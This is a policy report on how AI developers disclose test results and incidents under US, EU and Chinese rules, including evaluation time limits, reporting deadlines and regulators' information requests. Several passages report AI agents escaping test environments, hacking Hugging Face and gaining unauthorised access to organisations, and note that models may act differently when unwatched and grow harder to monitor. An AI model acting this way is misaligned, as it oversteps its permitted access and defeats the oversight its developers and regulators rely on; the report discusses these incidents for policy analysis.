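OpenAI and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed that SecureBio would have five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its assessment and ended up with four business days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said companies often give evaluators only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

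A short test can miss rare but dangerous behaviour. As a simplified example, suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks, and an evaluator can run 500 tasks a day. The evaluator has about an 18% chance of seeing the behaviour in four days, and about a 63% chance in twenty. Even a competent evaluator with a month to work could easily miss behaviour that would occur about 100 times a day once customers gave the model a million tasks a day.

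The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, doubts this. He wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results are also less accurate for systems of several agents than for a single model, because there are more sources of variation. Auditors for the accord's first layer will largely be examining what agents do, which is where evaluation methods are weakest.

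Conrad Stosz, of the nonprofit Transluce, called evaluations some of the best evidence available about a model's safety. Alex Mallen warned that results may not carry over to other settings, but thinks researchers have fairly strong evidence that current models aren't gaming their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. An audit can support a specific claim like that much better than a general statement that a model is safe.

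METR and Accenture both have ties to AI companies that complicate their independence. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it uses their products without paying for all the computing power. METR acknowledged in a report that this, along with its work on unreleased models, gives it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship" with them. Some of the staff on the project also had close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Accenture has a commercial conflict because it also works with Anthropic to promote Claude to businesses. NPR found that the two companies' press releases didn't mention this work.

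Some of these ties are unavoidable in a field with a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has assessed nuclear safety and worked on AI evaluations for the British government, said people with enough expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. Companies also choose their evaluators and decide what access to give them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies have "all the bargaining power" and called for laws that require outside evaluation and specify how extensive it should be.

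The administration may further narrow the choice of auditor. Eastland reports that Trump officials distrusted many safety evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. The president seems to have softened that position by endorsing outside auditors. But a company that wants to please the White House might still prefer a large consulting firm to a specialist nonprofit, even if the firm knows less about AI and sells the company more services.

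### What state laws compel

Developers face firmer duties under state law. California's S.B. 53 came into force in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to report serious safety incidents to a named state office.

| | California, S.B. 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives an incident report | The Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services |
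| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

California also requires disclosures that are closer to test results. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The accord has no equivalent to either requirement.

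The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A test showing that a model could help someone break into a small firm's network would probably fall outside that definition. Officials also receive summaries rather than transcripts or the model itself, so CAISI's voluntary agreements let the federal government learn more about a model than California's law lets the state learn. Neither state law requires developers to hand over customers' records.

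The penalties are small for companies of this size, but California can also impose them on a developer that breaks its own published safety framework. This gives some legal force to documents like those the companies promised at Seoul. California might fine a signatory that wrote the accord's outside audit into its framework and then skipped the audit, although breaking the accord itself carries no federal penalty.

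Illinois' S.B. 315 goes further because, as CSIS found, it kept a requirement for outside evaluators. NPR reported that no law mandated third-party evaluation, so it either overlooked the Illinois requirement or meant that it wasn't yet in force. Illinois would require the outside evaluation that the six companies have promised voluntarily in the accord.

These state duties may not last. Duball notes that Congress has already tried to override state AI rules. A new Congress led by Democrats could instead write some of those rules into federal law. LaCasse reports that Bill Gates has urged legislators to require safety disclosures and create a standalone AI regulator. The accord's signatories also agreed that "it may make sense to codify" its four steps.

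### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The federal government can already demand documents from these companies through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Baker Botts expects the commission to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents.

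An investigator could in principle obtain the auditor's report, which under the accord goes only to the board. The commission could also compare a company's public statements about its safeguards with what its own staff had written. If a company falsely advertised that it had met the accord's terms, the claim might count as deceptive, which would give the "morally binding" promise a legal consequence that its text lacks.

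But the commission's investigations of possible violations are a poor substitute for regular reporting. CAISI can't use documents about a past incident to determine whether the next model can break into a power company. Companies may also put less in writing or ask auditors to phrase their findings cautiously, because a candid report could later be used as evidence.

Ferguson's other job, as a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, makes this problem worse. The force wants companies to report problems quickly, and it is also considering how existing liability laws could apply to those companies. A company's lawyers will presumably assume that anything it tells the force could reach the commission. Ferguson has also warned against companies using safety concerns to win regulations that shut out competitors, so he may not see their calls for tougher rules as good faith.

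### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles began with a private meeting in September at Dumfries House, a Scottish estate associated with King Charles's charitable work. The King's guests included Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, and he urged them to keep AI under human control. The Ditchley Foundation, which organised the meeting, then developed the principles in confidential talks with participants, according to Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*. The foundation published them on 4 December, and the King hosted a reception at Buckingham Palace the same day.

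Accounts differ on whether the companies signed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. Constantin reports that Ditchley itself described people from those companies and Amazon as among those who worked on the principles. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the text as "developed with" the companies, and the Associated Press reported that representatives of four of them were "on hand" for its publication. It is safer to say that the companies took part, because Ditchley had good reason to advertise any signatures it had. Helping to draft a text doesn't commit a company to follow it.

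The ten principles are broad. They state that AI should serve people and the environment, that its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and that caution at the frontier is common sense. They also state that nobody should hold unaccountable power over the technology and that humans should remain accountable where the stakes are highest. Others concern fulfilling work and access to education. The principle closest to a disclosure requirement is that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", but it doesn't specify what a company should reveal or to whom. As Constantin summarises them, none of the principles creates a duty to report test results or customer data to a government.

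Ditchley said the principles were meant to offer values against which companies and governments could judge their choices, not to set out a system of regulation. Hassabis praised the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values and how countries should work together. James Arroyo, Ditchley's director, credited the King's ability to bring together people who might not otherwise have met. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI thought Britain had an advantage as a convener because it isn't competing with the United States and China for the lead in AI.

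Criticisms of the White House accord apply at least as strongly to a text this general. Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne warned that self-regulation could produce "only minimal safeguards". Senator Elizabeth Warren called it "a recipe for disaster", as Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* reports. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition that pushes developers into unsafe decisions. A statement of values does little to change that competition. A company that delayed a model out of prudence would still lose customers to one that didn't, and nobody could show that the second company had broken a specific promise.

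The principles could still matter if governments turn them into something more definite. Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who attended the reception, wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a global AI agreement for leaders to ratify in Manchester in November 2027. A text that the main American developers helped to write could be a useful starting point. He would also need the American government's support. According to MercoPress, President Trump rejected any pre-emptive regulation at the United Nations in September, after Burnham had called for common global standards.

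## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union has binding AI rules of the kind that President Trump rejected at the United Nations. Its AI Act sets duties for companies that supply general-purpose AI models (those that can do many tasks) on the European market. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet those duties.

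### How a voluntary code sits on a binding law

Article 53 of the Act applies to nearly every provider of a general-purpose model and covers technical documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds four safety duties, including evaluation and incident reporting, that apply only to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that come with the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it.

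The code's chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and its chapter on safety and security corresponds to Article 55. Article 55 requires a developer to evaluate its model, but only the code mentions giving officials sample transcripts from each test.

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission and a board of national representatives confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance. Signatories should face less paperwork and have more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance some other way.

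Sources differ on how much legal certainty signatories get. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that regulators will presume that a company following the code complies with the AI Act. But the code itself, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The code's wording is the safer guide, because the Act reserves a formal presumption of compliance for official technical standards. The Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the law.

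The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for another year. For models already on the market when the duties took effect, enforcement starts only in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

### The safety framework and the model report

Under the safety chapter, each signatory sends its safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The framework resembles those the companies promised at Seoul, but each signatory must also state in it whether governments influence its decisions to release models, and forecast when it will build a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far. The signatory sends the framework unredacted within five business days of approving it.

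The model report is where the AI Office gets test results. For each model with systemic risk, the company provides:

1. all evaluation results relevant to understanding those risks, with an account of how it ran and scored the tests;
2. at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
3. a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's full abilities drawn out;
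4. its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
5. any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, subject to existing confidentiality duties;
6. an outline of how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

This is much more than the 2023 White House commitments or the 2026 accord require. The comparison with and without safeguards also addresses Charnock and colleagues' worry that a developer might report only the more reassuring figures.

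An official can't learn much from five samples alone. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 5% of the transcripts from one evaluation. An official who reads five random transcripts has about a 23% chance of seeing an example, and would need to read 59 to raise that chance above 95%. The code partly solves this by letting the AI Office ask for a larger sample, although the company draws the random samples itself. It also requires companies to provide any transcript that materially affects how a risk should be understood.

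The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company may take up to 15 more business days, as long as it immediately sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. Officials may therefore not see the full test results until three weeks after the public gets the model. Google published the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 16 business days after release, one business day more than the extension allows, although the card was a public document and the code had not yet taken effect.

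Companies must update the report if something seriously undermines their case for the model's safety. For their most capable models, they must normally update it at least every six months. The code allows redactions that a country's national security laws require, so if CAISI tested an American company's model in a classified setting, the company might be unable to share the findings with the EU.

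The code doesn't give the AI Office the model itself, whereas CAISI's agreements give American testers a model before release. It requires companies to give enough independent evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Evaluators who follow the company's disclosure rules can publish what they find, and the company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

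By November 2025, OpenAI and xAI had both signed the code's safety chapter, and so had promised to send the AI Office detailed reports on dangerous models. That month, the Future of Life Institute found no promise from either company to notify a government of such a model. The institute may have counted only the companies' own policies.

### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

The deadline for a first report depends on the harm.

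| What the model contributed to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. A developer that takes a month to discover its agents' part in a hack therefore has not missed a deadline, even if its monitoring was poor. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it.

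The company then updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. By then it should have identified the root cause, including the prompts, outputs and failed safeguards that led to the incident. Reporting an incident doesn't count as admitting wrongdoing.

A worrying test result is not an incident if nobody comes to harm, but it should still appear in the model report.

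### What stays confidential, and whether officials get customer data

Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and the code applies this requirement to everything companies send the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office could therefore receive a company's full test results while the public sees only a short summary.

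The code does not require companies to include user records in any of its regular reports. Companies must monitor their models after release, and the suggested methods include collecting user feedback and analysing logs in ways that preserve privacy, but the companies keep the underlying data. The model report must describe how people have used the model and how the company expects them to use it, which the company could do with aggregated data.

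Customers' words are most likely to reach officials through incident reports. If someone used a chatbot to plan an attack, a proper account of the cause would probably quote or summarise that person's prompts. The code tells companies to make any redactions required by other EU laws, which would include data protection law, and it doesn't ask for the customer's name. So the AI Office might receive a few lines from one conversation, but not a customer list or a database of chats.

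### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies besides xAI as signatories. Many are European firms that may never build a model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter matters to only a few of the signatories.

| Position | Developers | How they show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 14 others | By following the code |
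| Signed the safety chapter only | xAI | By following the code on safety, and by other means on transparency and copyright |
| Not on the Commission's list | Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, among others | By other means |

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the code. He argued that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond what the AI Act required. xAI said it supported AI safety, but it considered the copyright rules overreach and thought other parts of the code and the Act would harm innovation.

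Kaplan had a point about the amount of detail, since five transcripts per test and a six-month development plan don't appear in the Act. But the AI Office must encourage codes that spell out the Act's duties, and a company that dislikes the code can propose another way to meet them. Refusing to sign seems unlikely to reduce legal uncertainty, because the company then has to guess what officials will accept.

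The Commission replied that companies outside the code would still have to prove that they complied with the Act. They might also face closer scrutiny, including more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office would know less about how they worked. Refusing to sign therefore means more questions and legal work for a company, and it doesn't exempt the company from anything in the Act. Meta must report serious incidents just as OpenAI must, but it hasn't promised to meet the code's deadlines.

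### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can:

1. demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance, under Article 91;
2. evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient, under Article 92;
3. require the company to reduce a risk;
4. restrict a model, or have it withdrawn or recalled from the European market;
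5. fine the company, under Article 101.

A company risks a fine for breaking its duties, ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or obstructing an evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports.

A hypothetical company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which is 3% of its turnover. For one with a turnover of €300 million, 3% is only €9 million, so the €15 million limit applies, which is 5% of its turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, and below that the maximum fine is more than 3% of turnover.

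The Commission sets the actual fine according to how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. Even a small fraction of €600 million would exceed the $1 million that California can impose for a violation. The possibility of losing the European market could matter more to a large developer than either fine.

The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German trade site's summary of a Heise report. Without them, the AI Office would have to rely mainly on what developers tell it. In an open letter, three European campaign groups ask the EU to build up its capacity to verify companies' claims. The groups also want the Commission to use its full range of penalties, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

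### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after gaining these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August, so 24 August is more likely to be right.

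Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the safety requests covered how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. Officials also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model once the public is using it. None of the accounts mentions a demand for customers' records.

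The other requests concerned copyright and went to developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered earlier informal questions.

Reports differ on how many companies received questions. Euractiv and Mondaq wrote that more than 30 received the copyright questions alone, while Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* gave more than 30 as the total. In October Virkkunen said that about 10 companies were asked about safety and about 20 about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, so a total of roughly 30 seems right. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, which she didn't name. Chinese law also requires the Chinese companies to file information with their own government.

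It is a little unclear whether the requests were binding. dpa and Mondaq call them binding, and Euractiv writes that companies have a legal duty to answer. But Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, the Commission would send a second request if the first went unanswered, and could fine the company for not replying only after that. A company that ignored the first letter would probably have been breaking the law without facing an immediate penalty.

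Signing the code did not protect companies from these questions, since both American companies that Virkkunen named have signed it. She also told Euractiv that some providers received no request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. Formal questioning may therefore depend more on a company's willingness to talk than on whether it signed. Outsiders can't test this without a full list of the companies that received requests, and it isn't known whether Meta was one of them.

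### OpenAI, Anthropic and models that escaped testing

The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about specific incidents. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, the AI Office wrote to the companies because it judged that the documents they had already volunteered were insufficient.

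Officials asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. Uuk writes that officials also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November.

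Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced a fine or any restriction on a model.

Any case will face the difficult question of whether the Act covers these models, which were still being tested. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised this question. The Act has exemptions for research and regulates models on the European market, and some lawyers think it doesn't apply to these models at all. A Commission official offered a compromise in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission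 won't apply the rules during testing but will once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

The official's reading makes practical sense, because a hacked company suffers the same damage whether or not the model was for sale. But it is an odd way to apply a safety rule, since developers would have no duty to contain a model until containment had failed. Bloomberg's sources described another approach, in which the Commission would treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The duty would then apply during the research, when the mistake happened, but this approach would depend on a narrow reading of the research exemptions.

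OpenAI and Anthropic may find it harder to make the same argument about the code. Both signed it, accepting that they should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market, and promising to report serious incidents over the same period. The Commission can't fine a company merely for breaking the code, but it could use those promises as evidence of what a careful developer does.

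### American objections to European rules

President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, according to Bloomberg, which expects the planned investigations to increase tensions. His administration relies on voluntary agreements to test AI, while the Commission can require answers and impose fines. In July the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, etailment reports.

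The evidence for deliberate targeting is mixed. The Commission also questioned Chinese companies, and it is considering cases against OpenAI and Anthropic after both disclosed serious intrusions. But Virkkunen has mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta too, and none of the reports explains why the Commission is considering cases against only two companies. She told TVN24 that Europe should build its own models faster to avoid depending on American and Chinese ones. An American critic could reasonably ask whether a regulator with that aim is neutral, but the aim doesn't make the questions about hacking less justified.

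Virkkunen argues that regulation is needed because competition has become so intense that companies may release products they haven't tested enough. She told dpa that talk of AI wiping out humanity could be marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. She also expects countries that now resist regulation to change their minds after serious incidents.

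Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that the EU renewed its push for a global AI agreement after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opportunity to work with Congress but said it would take time.

### European access to Claude Mythos

European officials got access to Anthropic's Mythos models much later than American and British evaluators did. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, eventually tested one of them, but the AI Office did not.

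| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, which UK AISI has already tested |
| Late May | Anthropic offers ENISA access |
| 1 June | The Commission confirms that it is negotiating |
| June | The White House restricts foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and later eases the limits |
| 10 September | The Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5, but will not get Mythos 5.1 |

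Anthropic had worked with the American government on testing the original model, and Britain was the only known foreign government with access before release, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. The EU got access about five months after the announcement and more than three months after Anthropic's offer. By then Anthropic had released a newer version that ENISA couldn't use. British testers didn't receive Mythos 5.1 either, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). So the EU's disadvantage compared with Britain was large in the spring but had narrowed by September.

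Anthropic limited access to Mythos because the model is very good at finding security flaws, which criminals could exploit before anyone repaired them. It first gave the model to selected companies and government bodies so they could fix their own systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said he was interested in providing Mythos to governments allied with the United States, so the company did not object to foreign access in principle.

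The Commission argued that officials need access to understand the risks of advanced AI. *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access*, a Reuters report published by CNA, quotes a Commission spokesman welcoming the talks in June. The two sides then spent months negotiating what kind of access ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would have. According to Mediafax, one issue was how much Anthropic could see of European systems while officials used the model in them. The agency has good reason to worry about that, because the weaknesses it finds would be valuable to an attacker.

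Britain probably got its head start partly because UK AISI had tested Anthropic's models since 2024 and doesn't regulate the company. ENISA had no comparable testing record, and a developer might reasonably fear that findings shared with one EU body would reach another with the power to fine it. Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg, so this explanation is a guess.

The White House's restrictions also held up the talks, so Anthropic wasn't solely responsible for the delay. But access to American models doesn't always take this long. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 11 September.

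The Commission already had its new enforcement powers when ENISA received Mythos 5, but it attributed the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, not to a legal demand. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models even before release, which is hard to reconcile with the official's statement that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing. The Commission has the most influence when a developer wants to sell a model in Europe, because it can restrict sales if the developer refuses an evaluation. It has much less influence over a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic made available only to organisations in the United States.

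## China: company pledges beside compulsory filings

Chinese AI developers have made voluntary safety commitments much like those of their American rivals, and these resemble the Seoul text in many places. The developers must also file a security assessment with a regulator before offering a chatbot to the public. The compulsory tests mostly concern what the chatbot will say.

### The commitments of December 2024

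Seventeen companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) identifies the broker as the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that takes guidance from China's industry ministry. CAICT, a think tank under the same ministry, announced the commitments.

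The ministry's backing gives these voluntary promises added weight. According to Singer, the alliance's recommendations and an industry pledge from 2019 and 2020 became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs a new pledge can therefore expect some of it to become law.

The English text from the China AI Industry Alliance (2024) contains six commitments on safety teams, model testing, data security, infrastructure, transparency and research. Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired them, but the wording differs in ways that affect what a company has to test and disclose. The table compares the Alliance text with the Seoul text in AGORA.

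| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | "Internal and external", for "severe and novel threats" | By specialist testers before a release or update, with priority for general reasoning and fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
| Limits on risk | Thresholds for "intolerable" risk, in a published framework | "Realistic safety risk baselines", with no duty to publish them |
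| Disclosure | Public reporting, with more detail for trusted actors such as home governments | Safety measures, capabilities and limitations, for "all stakeholders" |

The Chinese red-teaming clause is firmer on timing because it also covers updates. But it doesn't require outside testers or mention weapons or cyberattacks. If a model gave medical advice and could also help someone make a pathogen, the clause would clearly call for tests of the medical advice but let the company decide whether to test the model's ability to help make the pathogen.

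The Chinese companies also didn't promise to stop developing a model if it became too dangerous, which the Seoul signatories promised to do in extreme cases. Singer suggests that such limits may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted AI to boost the economy. The Chinese text does specifically mention safety measures for open-source releases, which matters because companies like DeepSeek let anyone download their models.

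Singer writes that both texts promote transparency towards governments. The Chinese one, though, names no government body and doesn't mention test results. It mentions customer data only to have companies protect it, by encrypting it and restricting access to "authorized use". That wording wouldn't prevent access by an official with legal authority.

### The revision of July 2025

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a government-backed network of research institutions, launched a revised version of the commitments in Shanghai in July 2025. CnAISDA's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025) gives the text in Chinese and English. Companies would now assess how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields" and "high-risk scenarios". A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation, including sharing experience in assessing risks.

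The new research clause also omits a phrase from the 2024 version, which had called for research on "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. The older wording looks more useful after the incidents of 2026, in which American companies' agents escaped from test environments.

It is less clear who accepted the revision. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) describes DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from this second round. A reader commenting on the article calls this misleading, because the revision was a plan for future work that no company had yet signed. The reader adds that DeepSeek and others had reported that same month on how they carried out the original commitments. CnAISDA's text lists no company signatories, which fits the reader's account, so DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence that it had backed out.

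CAICT, a state-backed body, said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and on testing to verify compliance. That work could eventually give it companies' test results under a voluntary scheme, but the framework sets no schedule for this.

Elmgren and colleagues found in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories to the Seoul commitments had done what they promised. DeepSeek, which never signed them, has tested its models internally for frontier risks, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in SCMP's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*. Unlike their American rivals, Chinese companies don't announce the details of such tests, so a company may be testing for dangerous capabilities without outsiders knowing.

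### The security assessment before launch

Compulsory filing dates from the Interim Measures for generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and six other bodies issued in July 2023. A company must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator if its service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Officials apply this rule to chatbots for the general public.

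The current tests come from a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally a recommended one, and the duty to file comes from the Interim Measures. But the drafters wrote it to support filing, testing and evaluation, so a company that ignores it would have to persuade the regulator some other way. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it.

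Each company builds three question banks and updates them at least once a month. It then tests its model on a random sample from each bank.

| Test | Smallest bank allowed | Smallest sample allowed | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers safe? | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers acceptable on both checks |
| Does the model refuse what it should? | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
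| Does it answer what it should? | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. The 90% threshold applies to the model's own output before any separate filtering, so a company can't make up for a poor model by blocking its bad answers before they reach the user.

Suppose two hypothetical companies test their models with the smallest samples allowed.

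| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, checked by people | 920 of 1,000 (92%) | 970 of 1,000 (97%) |
| Acceptable answers, checked by software | 935 of 1,000 (93.5%) | 980 of 1,000 (98%) |
| Refusals where it should refuse | 288 of 300 (96%) | 299 of 300 (99.7%) |
| Refusals where it should answer | 12 of 300 (4%) | 24 of 300 (8%) |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

Model B gives fewer unacceptable answers, but it fails because it refuses too many ordinary questions. It could have refused at most 15. Model A passes these tests even though 80 of its answers in the human check were unacceptable. (Both companies would also need the right paperwork, labels on generated images and videos, and measures to improve accuracy.)

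The pass marks are averages, so a model can pass despite failing every question on one topic. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on inciting people to overthrow the state. A model that gave unacceptable answers to all 50, and to no others, would still score about 97.5%. Chinese regulators would be unlikely to approve such a model, so they presumably look at more than the averages.

The company also writes its own test questions, and easy ones would inflate its score. The standard partly addresses this by offering the same methods to regulators and outside evaluators, who could repeat the tests with harder questions. CSET, which translated the standard, questions how far officials can enforce its stricter parts when Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

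A company that skips the process risks losing its product. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the regulator acted against more than 14,000 AI products that had broken the rules and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree (植德律师事务所). The digest's summary doesn't specify how many of those products had failed to file.

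### Political content and dangerous capabilities

The 31 risks fall into five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets |
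| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, invasion of privacy |
| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | Seriously wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance |

Political content is therefore an important part of the test, but not all of it. Three of the 31 risks directly concern the state: subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism. At least 400 of the 2,000 questions must cover the first group of risks as a whole. Many of the remaining risks, such as discrimination and breach of privacy, would concern regulators in any country.

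A model can't pass by refusing to discuss politics. The bank of questions it should answer must include at least 20 each on China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs". The model must answer nearly all of these, and any answer in the main test that incites subversion or harms the national image counts against it.

None of the 31 risks is about what a model could enable a skilled attacker to do. An answer that explained how to make a nerve agent would probably count as endangering national security or people's health. But evaluators would be judging the model's safeguards, whereas CAISI and UK AISI mainly test abilities such as knowledge of chemistry or skill at breaking into networks.

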